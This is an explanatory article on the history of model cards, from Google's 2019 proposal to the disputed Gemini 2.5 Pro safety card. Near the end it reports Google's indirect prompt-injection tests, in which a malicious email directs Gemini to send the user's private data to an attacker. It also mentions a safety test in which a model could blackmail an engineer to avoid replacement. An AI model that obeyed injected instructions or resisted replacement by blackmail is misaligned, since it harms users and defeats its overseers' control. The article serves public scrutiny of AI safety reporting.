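# Model cards: Google's 2019 invention and its record of documenting its own AI models

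## 2018–2019: What the original paper asked for

A model card is a short public document released with a trained machine learning model. It describes what the model is for, how the developers tested it, what results they got and where the model fails. Nine researchers, eight at Google and one at the University of Toronto, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They asked anyone who releases a model to publish a card of one or two pages with it. They presented the idea in Atlanta in January 2019, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Other companies have since adopted model cards, and Google now publishes them for its Gemini models.

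### Models without paperwork

In 2018, there was no standard for documenting trained models. Mitchell and colleagues observed that the documentation developers did supply contained very little about performance, intended uses or likely pitfalls. Errors therefore came to light after release, when the people they affected reported them. One of those people was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, whose face some commercial recognition software could not find.

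Buolamwini then worked with Timnit Gebru to measure the problem. Gebru was at Microsoft Research at the time and soon afterwards co-authored the model cards paper. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial classifiers that label a face male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Google had no public product of this kind to test. Existing benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Overall, the classifiers were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time, which a company might well have used to justify a launch. But their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

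Customers could not have foreseen this. None of the three vendors' documentation included results on existing benchmarks or mentioned the training data, and Microsoft admitted only that its service "may not always be 100% precise".

Mitchell and colleagues borrowed from older industries that had faced the same difficulty. Electronics manufacturers supply datasheets that give each component's performance under different test conditions. Crash testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after studies of real side-on collisions found that serious head injuries were more common among women than among men. Medical trials that included only men had led to overdosing in women.

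The medical precedent is the most instructive because regulators tried encouragement first and it did not work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began formally encouraging companies to look at subgroups in 1985, but years later its reviews found that in about half of cases companies were not doing so consistently. Since 1998, a binding FDA rule, *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications*, has required companies to present safety and effectiveness data by gender, age and race. The rule covers only data that a company has already collected, so one commenter called the proposal "relatively meaningless". Model cards share this weakness, since developers can break results down only by traits labelled in the test data. Model cards also started out as a voluntary practice, as subgroup analysis had in medicine.

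Within machine learning, the document most similar to a model card is the datasheet for datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea of electronics datasheets to the data that developers use to train and test models. It lists questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. A model card complements a datasheet by describing the trained model rather than the data.

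### From model details to factors

The card has nine sections, which developers may adapt to the model and its context.

The first section of a model card, model details, covers who built the model and when, its version and type, how the developers trained it, its licence, and where to send questions. Readers can use the developer's name to consider possible conflicts of interest, and the version number to match a known bug to the right model.

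The intended use section lists the tasks and users the developers had in mind, then the uses they consider out of scope. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope list. One of the paper's examples is a warning against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens, the word-like chunks that software splits text into.

Factors are the conditions under which a model's performance may vary. Mitchell and colleagues divide them into groups, instruments and environments. Groups are people who share a characteristic such as age, gender or skin type. Instruments are the devices that capture the input; a face detector may do worse with one camera or lens than with another. Environments are the surroundings in which the model runs, such as low light or humid air, which tend to make face detection less accurate.

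The paper asks developers to list the factors they think are relevant and the factors they tested, and to explain any difference between the two lists. Developers of a face detector, for example, might have to disclose that skin type probably affects its performance but that they didn't measure the effect because they lacked labelled photographs. Labels for race and gender are sensitive, so the paper recommends using datasets in which people have identified themselves, or labels that clearly record an observer's perception.

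### Metrics and the four error rates

In the metrics section, developers state which performance measures they chose to report and why. They also give the decision threshold (the score above which the model's output counts as a "yes") and explain how they estimated uncertainty.

For a model that sorts cases into yes and no, Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four error rates, calculated from the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Their paper's explanation of two of the rates is muddled, but *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018), a survey the paper cites, gives the formulas clearly.

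A hypothetical example shows why a single error rate is not enough. A smile detector processes 1,000 photos of older men, 300 of whom are smiling. It misses 30 of the smiles and wrongly reports smiles in 70 of the other photos. In 1,000 photos of young women, 700 of whom are smiling, it misses 70 smiles and wrongly reports 30.

| Error rate | Formula | Older men | Young women |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 70/700 = 10% | 30/300 = 10% |
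| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 30/300 = 10% | 70/700 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 70/340 = 20.6% | 30/660 = 4.5% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 30/660 = 4.5% | 70/340 = 20.6% |

When the detector detects a smile, it is wrong 20.6% of the time for older men and 4.5% of the time for young women. When it detects no smile, these figures are reversed. The difference arises because fewer of the older men are smiling, so false positives make up a larger share of the smiles it detects. A developer who published only the false positive and false negative rates could truthfully report that the detector treats both groups alike.

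This is a matter of arithmetic, and better engineering short of perfection will not remove it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation that ties the rates together. Writing p for the share of a group that is truly positive, and using the initials of the rates in the table, it is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate, above zero, but different values of p, their false discovery rates must differ. Chouldechova's own example was COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races. Both findings were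 correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and because those rates differed, a score that was equally reliable for both races could not also have equal error rates.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" therefore asks for all four rates and an explanation of which ones the developers prioritised and why. Readers of a card may also disagree about what matters. The operator of a surveillance system may want few false negatives, while the people under surveillance have more reason to worry about false positives.

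### Data, results and warnings

The evaluation data section names the test datasets, gives the reasons for choosing them and describes any preprocessing. Mitchell and colleagues want at least some of the test data to be public, so that third parties can use it. They also want the data to include hard cases. If a company builds a model for a workplace where the staff are much alike, it may be worth testing the model once on people like them and again on people unlike them, such as children and the elderly.

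"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a model card should ideally describe the training data in as much detail as the evaluation data. Where the training data are proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, it asks only for basic details, such as how the data are distributed over groups.

The quantitative analyses are the core of the card. Developers must *disaggregate* results, reporting them separately for each factor they tested, with confidence intervals where possible. Unitary results cover one factor at a time, such as all women or all older people, while intersectional results cover a combination, such as older women. The term "intersectional" goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who discussed a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges answered that the company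 hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women had no chance of a job.

*Gender Shades* shows the same pattern in numbers. IBM's classifier misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but nobody could have inferred its 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women from those two unitary results. Each further split leaves fewer test examples in each group, which widens the confidence intervals and makes it more important to report them.

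Under ethical considerations, developers note any sensitive data, any bearing on health or safety, the risks they foresee, the steps they took to reduce them, and known uses that are especially fraught. If they cannot determine a risk, they should record that they considered it. The model card keeps these questions in a separate section, and there is some reason to doubt how well that works. Gebru and colleagues had a similar section in an early version of the datasheet, but they deleted it and spread the questions over the other sections after finding that product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together.

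The card ends with a section on caveats and recommendations, where developers put whatever the other sections left out, including further tests that the results suggest, groups missing from the test data, and what an ideal test set would contain.

### Two sample cards

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. The first covers a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018. They trained and tested it on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs with labels for age and gender. The card lists the detector as suitable for light uses, such as finding smiling photos or describing pictures to blind people, but not for emotion detection, because the annotators had labelled the look of a face and not the feeling behind it.

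The card lists all four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling, which draws many random samples, with replacement, from the test results and measures how much the rate varies between them. Many of the smiles the detector reported on older men's faces were not there, giving that group a much higher false discovery rate than the others. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training on pictures of older men. As the invented example shows, a high false discovery rate may partly reflect how rarely a group smiles in the photos. Readers can check for this only because the card also lists the false positive rate.

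The smile card gives no results by skin type because CelebA has no skin-type labels. *Gender Shades* had just found disparities by skin type in three companies' systems. The card's caveats mention the omission and cite those findings, so readers learn what was not tested, as the format's designers had hoped.

The second card covers a widely known product, the toxicity classifier in Perspective API. This service from Google's Jigsaw unit scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw meant it to support human moderators and advised against fully automated moderation. (The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) The card only briefly describes the training data, which are proprietary and include comments from Wikipedia and *The New York Times* labeled by crowdworkers.

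The test data came from earlier work at Jigsaw. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues reported that an early classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had learned to associate the word with toxicity. To measure the effect, they wrote friendly and abusive template sentences and inserted identity terms into each, which produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

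Their metric, pinned AUC, builds on a common measure called AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pinned AUC is calculated on an equal mix of comments that contain a given term and comments sampled from the full set. The value falls if the model scores harmless comments with the term above toxic comments without it.

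Mitchell and colleagues compared versions 1 and 5 of the classifier. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly after Jigsaw had worked on the bias. They concluded that a card should be updated with every release. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) published figures for a similar comparison of versions 1 and 6. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay", from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian".

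The same researchers also found a flaw in the metric, pinned AUC. When they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set, version 1's value for that term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model was as biased as before. Pinned AUC is reliable only if every term has the same balance of toxic and harmless examples, which is rare in real comments. The synthetic sentences had that balance, so the flaw probably had little effect on the sample card. But a developer who used the same metric on real comments could have unknowingly published a number that understated the model's bias. Jigsaw's researchers used the replacement metrics in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) and found that version 6 had reduced the bias against these terms but not eliminated it.

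### What the paper conceded

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal left much to the discretion of whoever fills in the card. Companies did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques or private information, and might disclose less than academic groups. They wrote that the training data section "may not be possible to provide in practice". At the time, few test sets had the labels needed to break down results by group, and collecting those labels can intrude on people's privacy.

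The paper's most serious concession is that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on its author's integrity. The team thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or accidental. They therefore called the card one transparency tool among many and named others to use alongside it, including third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better channels for users' complaints. *Gender Shades* had been a third-party audit, for which Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the vendors' public services and their own test set.

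## 2019–2024: Google's tools, data cards and the spread to other companies

Google published its first model cards for commercial products on November 21, 2019, ten months after the Atlanta conference. They covered the face detection and object detection features of its Cloud Vision service. Frey (2019) presented them as examples in *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* and invited feedback through a dedicated website.

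Google's *Face Detection* card is an interactive web page where readers choose a test dataset and a characteristic, such as face size or perceived skin tone, and see how performance varies. The detector may miss faces that are blurred, badly lit, partly hidden or turned away from the camera, and Google warns against using it to estimate crowd size. Paid annotators judged the age, gender presentation and skin tone of the people in the test photos. Recall, the share of faces that the detector finds, differed by less than 3% between groups on each of these traits.

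Mitchell and colleagues had asked for four error rates, and recall corresponds to only one of them, the false negative rate. Reporting recall alone is defensible for a face detector, because a lamp mistaken for a face has no age or skin tone, so the error can't be assigned to a group. Google also left out any category with 400 or fewer examples, which avoids noisy figures but omits results for the smallest groups.

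### The Model Card Toolkit

Model cards take a lot of work to produce. In July 2020 Google released the Model Card Toolkit, free software for assembling them. Fang and Miao (2020) described it in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* as a way to streamline the process.

*Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (Shukla, 2020) works through an example with a model that tells cats from dogs. The developer enters the model's name, a short description, its owners, version and licence, and its accuracy overall, on cats and on dogs. The developer then adds the intended use, limitations (the model cannot classify other animals) and ethical considerations, and can include graphs of the data and results. The toolkit stores all this in a structured file and formats it as a web page or text file.

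Developers who used TensorFlow Extended, Google's software for running machine learning in production, could have the toolkit fill in performance statistics and the make-up of the data automatically. They still had to write the sections on intended use, limitations and ethics, which require the most judgement.

Few public projects seem to have used the toolkit. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub and, after removing duplicates and false hits, found only one project that used it. Companies may have used it privately.

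Nobody maintains the original toolkit any more. In *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, codesue announced on GitHub that Google had handed it to a volunteer group. The last release listed on piwheels' *model-card-toolkit* page dates from April 2023, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last code change in July 2023. The project's owner archived it on September 27, 2024, making it read-only.

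### Data cards

Google's researchers also developed a companion format for datasets, described in *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022). They worked with 12 teams at the company over two years and produced 22 cards, covering text, images, audio, video and tables. Their template has 31 themes, including who funded the dataset, where the data came from, how people labelled it, how long the publisher will keep it, and which skews are known. The cards are meant to record what readers could not work out by inspecting the data.

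The template handles each theme at three levels of detail, which Pushkarna and colleagues call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. Take sensitive traits such as race or religion:

- A telescope question asks whether the dataset contains any, and offers a list to tick.
- A periscope question asks, for each trait ticked, whether the team collected it on purpose or whether others could merely infer it from the data.
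- A microscope question asks why the team included the trait and how that might affect use of the dataset.

On the finished page the answers become more detailed from left to right, so a policy reviewer can stop early and an engineer can read on. Dataset teams found the microscope questions the hardest, because they had to put into words what they had known only implicitly. Those answers were also the most useful for assessing risk.

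Pushkarna and colleagues tested drafts on nine outside readers, surveyed 191 people at Google about what they needed to know, and ran a three-day study with 30 of its experts. None of the experts could name an exemplary piece of documentation, though they quickly came up with bad ones. When teams made trial cards, some copied a finished card for a similar dataset and carried over its errors, and some wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. In response, the researchers created a rubric for reviewers to rate a card from poor to outstanding on five dimensions, such as accountability and risk.

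A data card differs from a datasheet mainly in how people write and read it. Gebru and colleagues wanted open questions in datasheets and opposed automation, because answering by hand makes a dataset's creators reflect on their choices. Data cards start with tick-box answers, which let readers search and compare hundreds of datasets. Software can fill in some of the statistics, but people still have to explain assumptions and decisions.

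Both formats work best if the team starts writing before the dataset is finished. The teams in Google's two case studies started afterwards, and the card felt like extra work. One team, which was building a set of Wikipedia biographies for testing translation, spent about 20 hours on its card. Writing it made the team rethink design decisions, which delayed the project, and its members said the feedback would have been more useful at the design stage.

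The other case study produced the card for *Open Images Extended* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 100,000 photos in which paid workers in India drew 454,331 boxes around people and labelled each person's perceived gender presentation and age range. Schumann and colleagues built it to check whether person-detection software works equally well for everyone. According to the card, the labels must not be used to train gender or age classifiers, and they record an onlooker's impression, not anyone's identity.

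According to the card, workers marked 38.3% of boxes as predominantly masculine, 22.2% as predominantly feminine and 39.5% as unknown. Only 2.0% of boxes, or about 9,000, show people perceived as older, which leaves little data for intersectional results on older people.

Google's internal reviewers asked whether it was acceptable to have so many traits marked unknown. The team investigated and added a section on box sizes. Nearly half of the boxes with both traits unknown cover less than 1% of the photo, compared with 17.2% of those with both traits labelled. Many of the people were too far away or too well hidden to judge. The section lets users of the dataset see that the unknowns come largely from small figures rather than careless labelling.

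In November 2022 Google followed up with free workshop materials, introduced in *The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022). The materials contain 33 activities in four modules. Ask and Inspect help an organisation design and check its own template, while Answer and Audit help teams fill it in and evaluate the result before publication. One Google team used its template throughout a dataset's life, from researchers' first request to final approval.

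### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

By then two of the model card's inventors had left the company on bad terms. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that Gebru had set conditions for staying, according to The Next Web. He told staff that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted.

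Gebru said Google fired her over a message to an internal email list in which she accused the company of supporting diversity only in words (Fortune, 2020). More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell, who had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Later that year she joined Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download. There she worked with Ezinwanne Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick on a guidebook to model cards, an annotated template and a tool for writing the cards. Hugging Face released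 all three in December 2022.

### From model cards to system cards

Hugging Face did more than any other company to make the term familiar. It shows each model's description file under the label "Model Card". Its format adds sections missing from the 2019 paper, including ones on environmental impact and how to start using the model. But nobody checks what the developer writes, and a card can be a single sentence.

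Other organisations adopted the idea under various names. NVIDIA and Salesforce published model cards for some of their models, and Amazon built a model card tool into its SageMaker service. IBM had FactSheets, based on the declarations of conformity that manufacturers issue, and Microsoft wrote "transparency notes" for its AI services. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office provides templates for data cards and model cards in *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance*.

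OpenAI wrote an early model card for its language model GPT-2, which the newsletter Dynamically Typed noticed alongside Google's first two. OpenAI later moved to a different format, the system card. Meta had used that name in February 2022 for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts, reasoning that such a product combines many models and that a card for each would not explain the whole. Two months later OpenAI took up the idea in its risk document for the image generator DALL·E 2. The document covered both the model and the safeguards around it, such as prompt filters, access limits and monitoring for abuse.

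System cards quickly became longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, is about 60 pages long and mostly covers dangerous or undesirable behaviour and the attempts to reduce it. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to describe the training data or the size of the model, citing competition and safety. Readers therefore learned much more about risks than they could have from a card of one or two pages, but less about how OpenAI had made the model.

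Readers can now infer little about a card's contents from its name or length. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has about 120 pages. It covers tests for help with biological weapons, a simulated office in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, and an assessment of the model's possible welfare. xAI's model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, has fewer than ten pages. It reports how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it deceives, and how it scores on tests of knowledge about weapons and hacking, but describes the training data only in general terms.

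Google also changed its approach. In 2020, Fang and Miao expected model cards to benefit developers, regulators and downstream users. On its *Model Cards* website, Google now describes the cards as "technical artifacts" designed for developers and other technical readers, but adds that regulators and end users may find them useful. It also says that a card may be part of a longer technical report.

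### What developers fill in and what they leave out

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined Hugging Face as it stood on October 1, 2022. Of the 74,970 models counted, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The number of models was then doubling every 22 weeks, so these shares may be quite different today.

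Software searched the cards for keywords to establish which sections they contained. The results for five of the sections were:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model and left out how well it works and where it fails. Evaluation sections, where they existed, tended to report averages over a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that was the point of the original proposal. Over time, training and environmental sections became more common and the other sections became rarer. About 85% of the environmental sections came from model-building tools that insert the text automatically, which suggests that developers will supply information if it takes no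 effort.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose documentation it did not change.

The cards went online in two batches a week apart. In the second batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect there. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and applied to the comparison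 models too. It remains unclear whether developers gain any users by writing a good card.

Bhat and colleagues examined fewer documents, but more closely. They turned the 2019 proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 132 documents: 50 from Hugging Face, 24 model cards from GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 ordinary GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards. They checked only whether information was present, not whether it was correct or complete.

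For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained the information, even by this lenient standard. Only 32% named uses to avoid, and only 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% supported their ethical discussion with measurements. Company cards did best on half of the questions. On average, the Hugging Face cards were about as informative as the GitHub descriptions that weren't labelled as model cards.

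The quality of model cards varied, even within one company. One Salesforce card's only discussion of ethics was that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Another Salesforce card, for the language model CTRL, described outside reviews and the steps the company had taken against misuse. NVIDIA's card for PeopleNet, which detects people and bags in images, specified that the model may miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden.

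Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that shows the sections of a model card next to the developer's code, explains what belongs in each, and flags any left empty. They gave 16 data scientists a flawed card to improve, eight with the tool and eight without. Three of the data scientists with the tool added something about ethics, and none of the others did.

That is weak evidence, because if three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, chance alone would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. The researchers cautioned that a laboratory is a poor place to study such prompts, since they had just reminded both groups what a model card should contain. DocML helped people find the code that a section described, but it did not help them notice mistakes. The card contradicted the code in three places, giving each group of eight 24 chances to correct an error. The group with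 DocML corrected nine, compared with ten in the group without it.

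## 2023–2025: Public promises and the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Between July 2023 and May 2024, Google agreed to three sets of voluntary commitments on reporting publicly about its most capable models. Until then, publishing a model card had been entirely the company's choice. No court could enforce the commitments, but outsiders could now hold Google to their wording. In 2025, critics accused the company of breaking all three with a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

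### Three sets of promises

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments by seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, points out that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. According to a summary by SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases".

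*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted what the reports should contain: safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment. Companies had to include dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly disclose them. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they also committed to internal and external red-teaming (adversarial testing) for all major public releases within scope.

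In October 2023 Google agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct that calls for companies to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

The most detailed promises date from May 21, 2024, when 16 organisations agreed to a text that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, the signatories undertook to:

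- assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate";
- report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses;
- be open about how they carry out their risk assessments, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit";
- explain how governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all".

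A company that withholds details from the public should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government, which for Google is the US government. None of the three sets of promises included a publication deadline or a definition of "release".

### From preview to technical report

Google had described Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 in technical reports. Outside groups, including a government body, had tested Gemini 1.5, as Google (2025) recounted in a submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors the G7 code. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public got the model well before the documentation. Press coverage, chiefly by TIME, and the dates on Google's documents give this sequence:

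| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and, within days, opens it to all free users |
| April 2 | Google tells Fortune that a safety report and model cards are "forthcoming" |
| April 16 | Google publishes the first model card |
| April 28 | Google expands the card to 17 pages, with results on dangerous capabilities |
| May 9 | Google revises the card to cover a newer preview |
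| June 17 | Date of the technical report |
| June 27 | Google revises the card again |
| August 29 | An activist group publishes a letter of protest from 60 UK parliamentarians |

The model card came 22 days after the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, and the technical report came 12 weeks after the preview. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrote that the longer report appeared "months after the full version was released", but that cannot be right. In the May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), general availability (GA) was still in the future. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated June 17 and mentions the version that "went to GA". The report was therefore published at most 39 days after general availability.

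### What the April card contained

The April 16 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages and a cover. It is longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had in mind in 2018, but leaves out much of what they asked for. Google listed scores on 12 capability benchmarks, most of them alongside results for five competing models. It described the training data in two short paragraphs, naming broad types such as web documents, code and images. Under intended use, it named four strengths, including "advanced coding", but no uses to avoid. It did not break down any result by group.

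The safety results consisted of five automated tests, and for each one Google gave only the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without the underlying rates, readers could not tell how often either model broke the rules. Google also changed the tests as it went along, so the figures moved:

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | April card, March version | May card, March version | June report, final version |
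|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, multilingual | −2.1% | −2.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, image prompts | −4.2% | −0.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% | +18.4% |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% | +14.8% |

The April and May columns describe the same model. Google said in May that it had improved its tests and that readers should not compare the results with those in earlier cards. For image prompts, most of the improvement reported in April disappeared with the new tests, and the final version did slightly worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's staff checked the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. They may well be right, but nobody else can check this from the published figures.

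### Dangerous capabilities

The largest gap in the April card was in its coverage of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's policy for testing whether a model could cause severe harm. Google listed FSF evaluations among the tests it had run but gave no results. In the card's opening note, Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

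By May 9, Google had removed that sentence. The new note said only that Google might update model cards from time to time. About half of the expanded card covers FSF results, so Google did publish the promised content, but it dropped the commitment to publish such reports regularly.

The framework sets critical capability levels (CCLs) in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and deceptive behaviour. A model that reaches a CCL could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google set an alert threshold well below each level to give itself time to prepare. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the CCLs but had crossed one alert threshold, for "Cyber Uplift Level 1", the point at which a model makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. Google thought a model might reach that level within months, and planned to test more often and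 speed up its work on safeguards.

This was arguably the most important safety finding about the model, and people had been using the model for weeks before they could read about the finding. On a benchmark of hacking skills, the March version solved 4 of the 12 challenges meant for experienced professionals, and the version in the June report solved 6.

The May card also shows that such results can be hard to interpret. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take human experts several hours, the main text gives the model's average as roughly 10–30% of expert performance, while the summary table gives it as 0.73, on a scale where 1 matches a good human solution. Google had recalculated the table but evidently did not update the text. In June it instead reported the model's best attempts, which scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions.

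It is unclear when Google ran these tests. In April it included the FSF evaluations among activities "held prior to release". In the May card, Google removed those words and wrote instead that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL. The framework permits relying on earlier tests, since the alert thresholds are meant to cover models developed before the next round of testing. But Google's explanation does not show how much it knew about Gemini 2.5 itself on March 25.

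### What the technical report added

The June report covers far more. Google used other Gemini models as attackers and judges for automated red-teaming. The attackers elicited violations of the dangerous-content policy in 24.3% of cases, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Unlike the figures in the cards, these are actual rates, but they measure performance under deliberate attack, not in everyday use.

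Google also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. A malicious email contained instructions for Gemini to send the user's private information to the attacker. The three attack methods succeeded in 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of 500 scenarios. All three results were better than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but a developer planning to connect the model to an inbox would have wanted to know them in March.

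According to the report, Gemini models asked about people in photos tended to make more unfounded inferences about those with lighter skin. Model cards were invented to disclose this kind of bias, but Google published no figures, so readers can't tell how large the disparity is.

The report also describes testing by outside groups, which Google paid but did not name. They spent several weeks examining the model for risks including scheming, cyberattacks, weapons and radicalisation. They could switch off the safety filters but could not look inside the model. They tested the May 6 preview, not the version that became generally available. Google summarised their findings in general terms. In chemistry and biology, for example, the testers found the model's answers accurate but too broad to help an attacker.

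### The critics and Google's replies

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported his two explanations for the missing results: either Google had not finished its safety testing, or it had decided to withhold results until all its users had the model. The second is hard to reconcile with Google's release of the model to free users in the first days.

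Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full safety report only once per model family, because versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. The May card partly addresses this concern, since Google updated it for the new preview. But Google repeated only some of the FSF cybersecurity tests and relied on the March results for the rest of the FSF tests.

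Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to the order of events, telling Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discussed the April card with TechCrunch. According to *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, his comments reflected growing concern about how the industry discloses risks.

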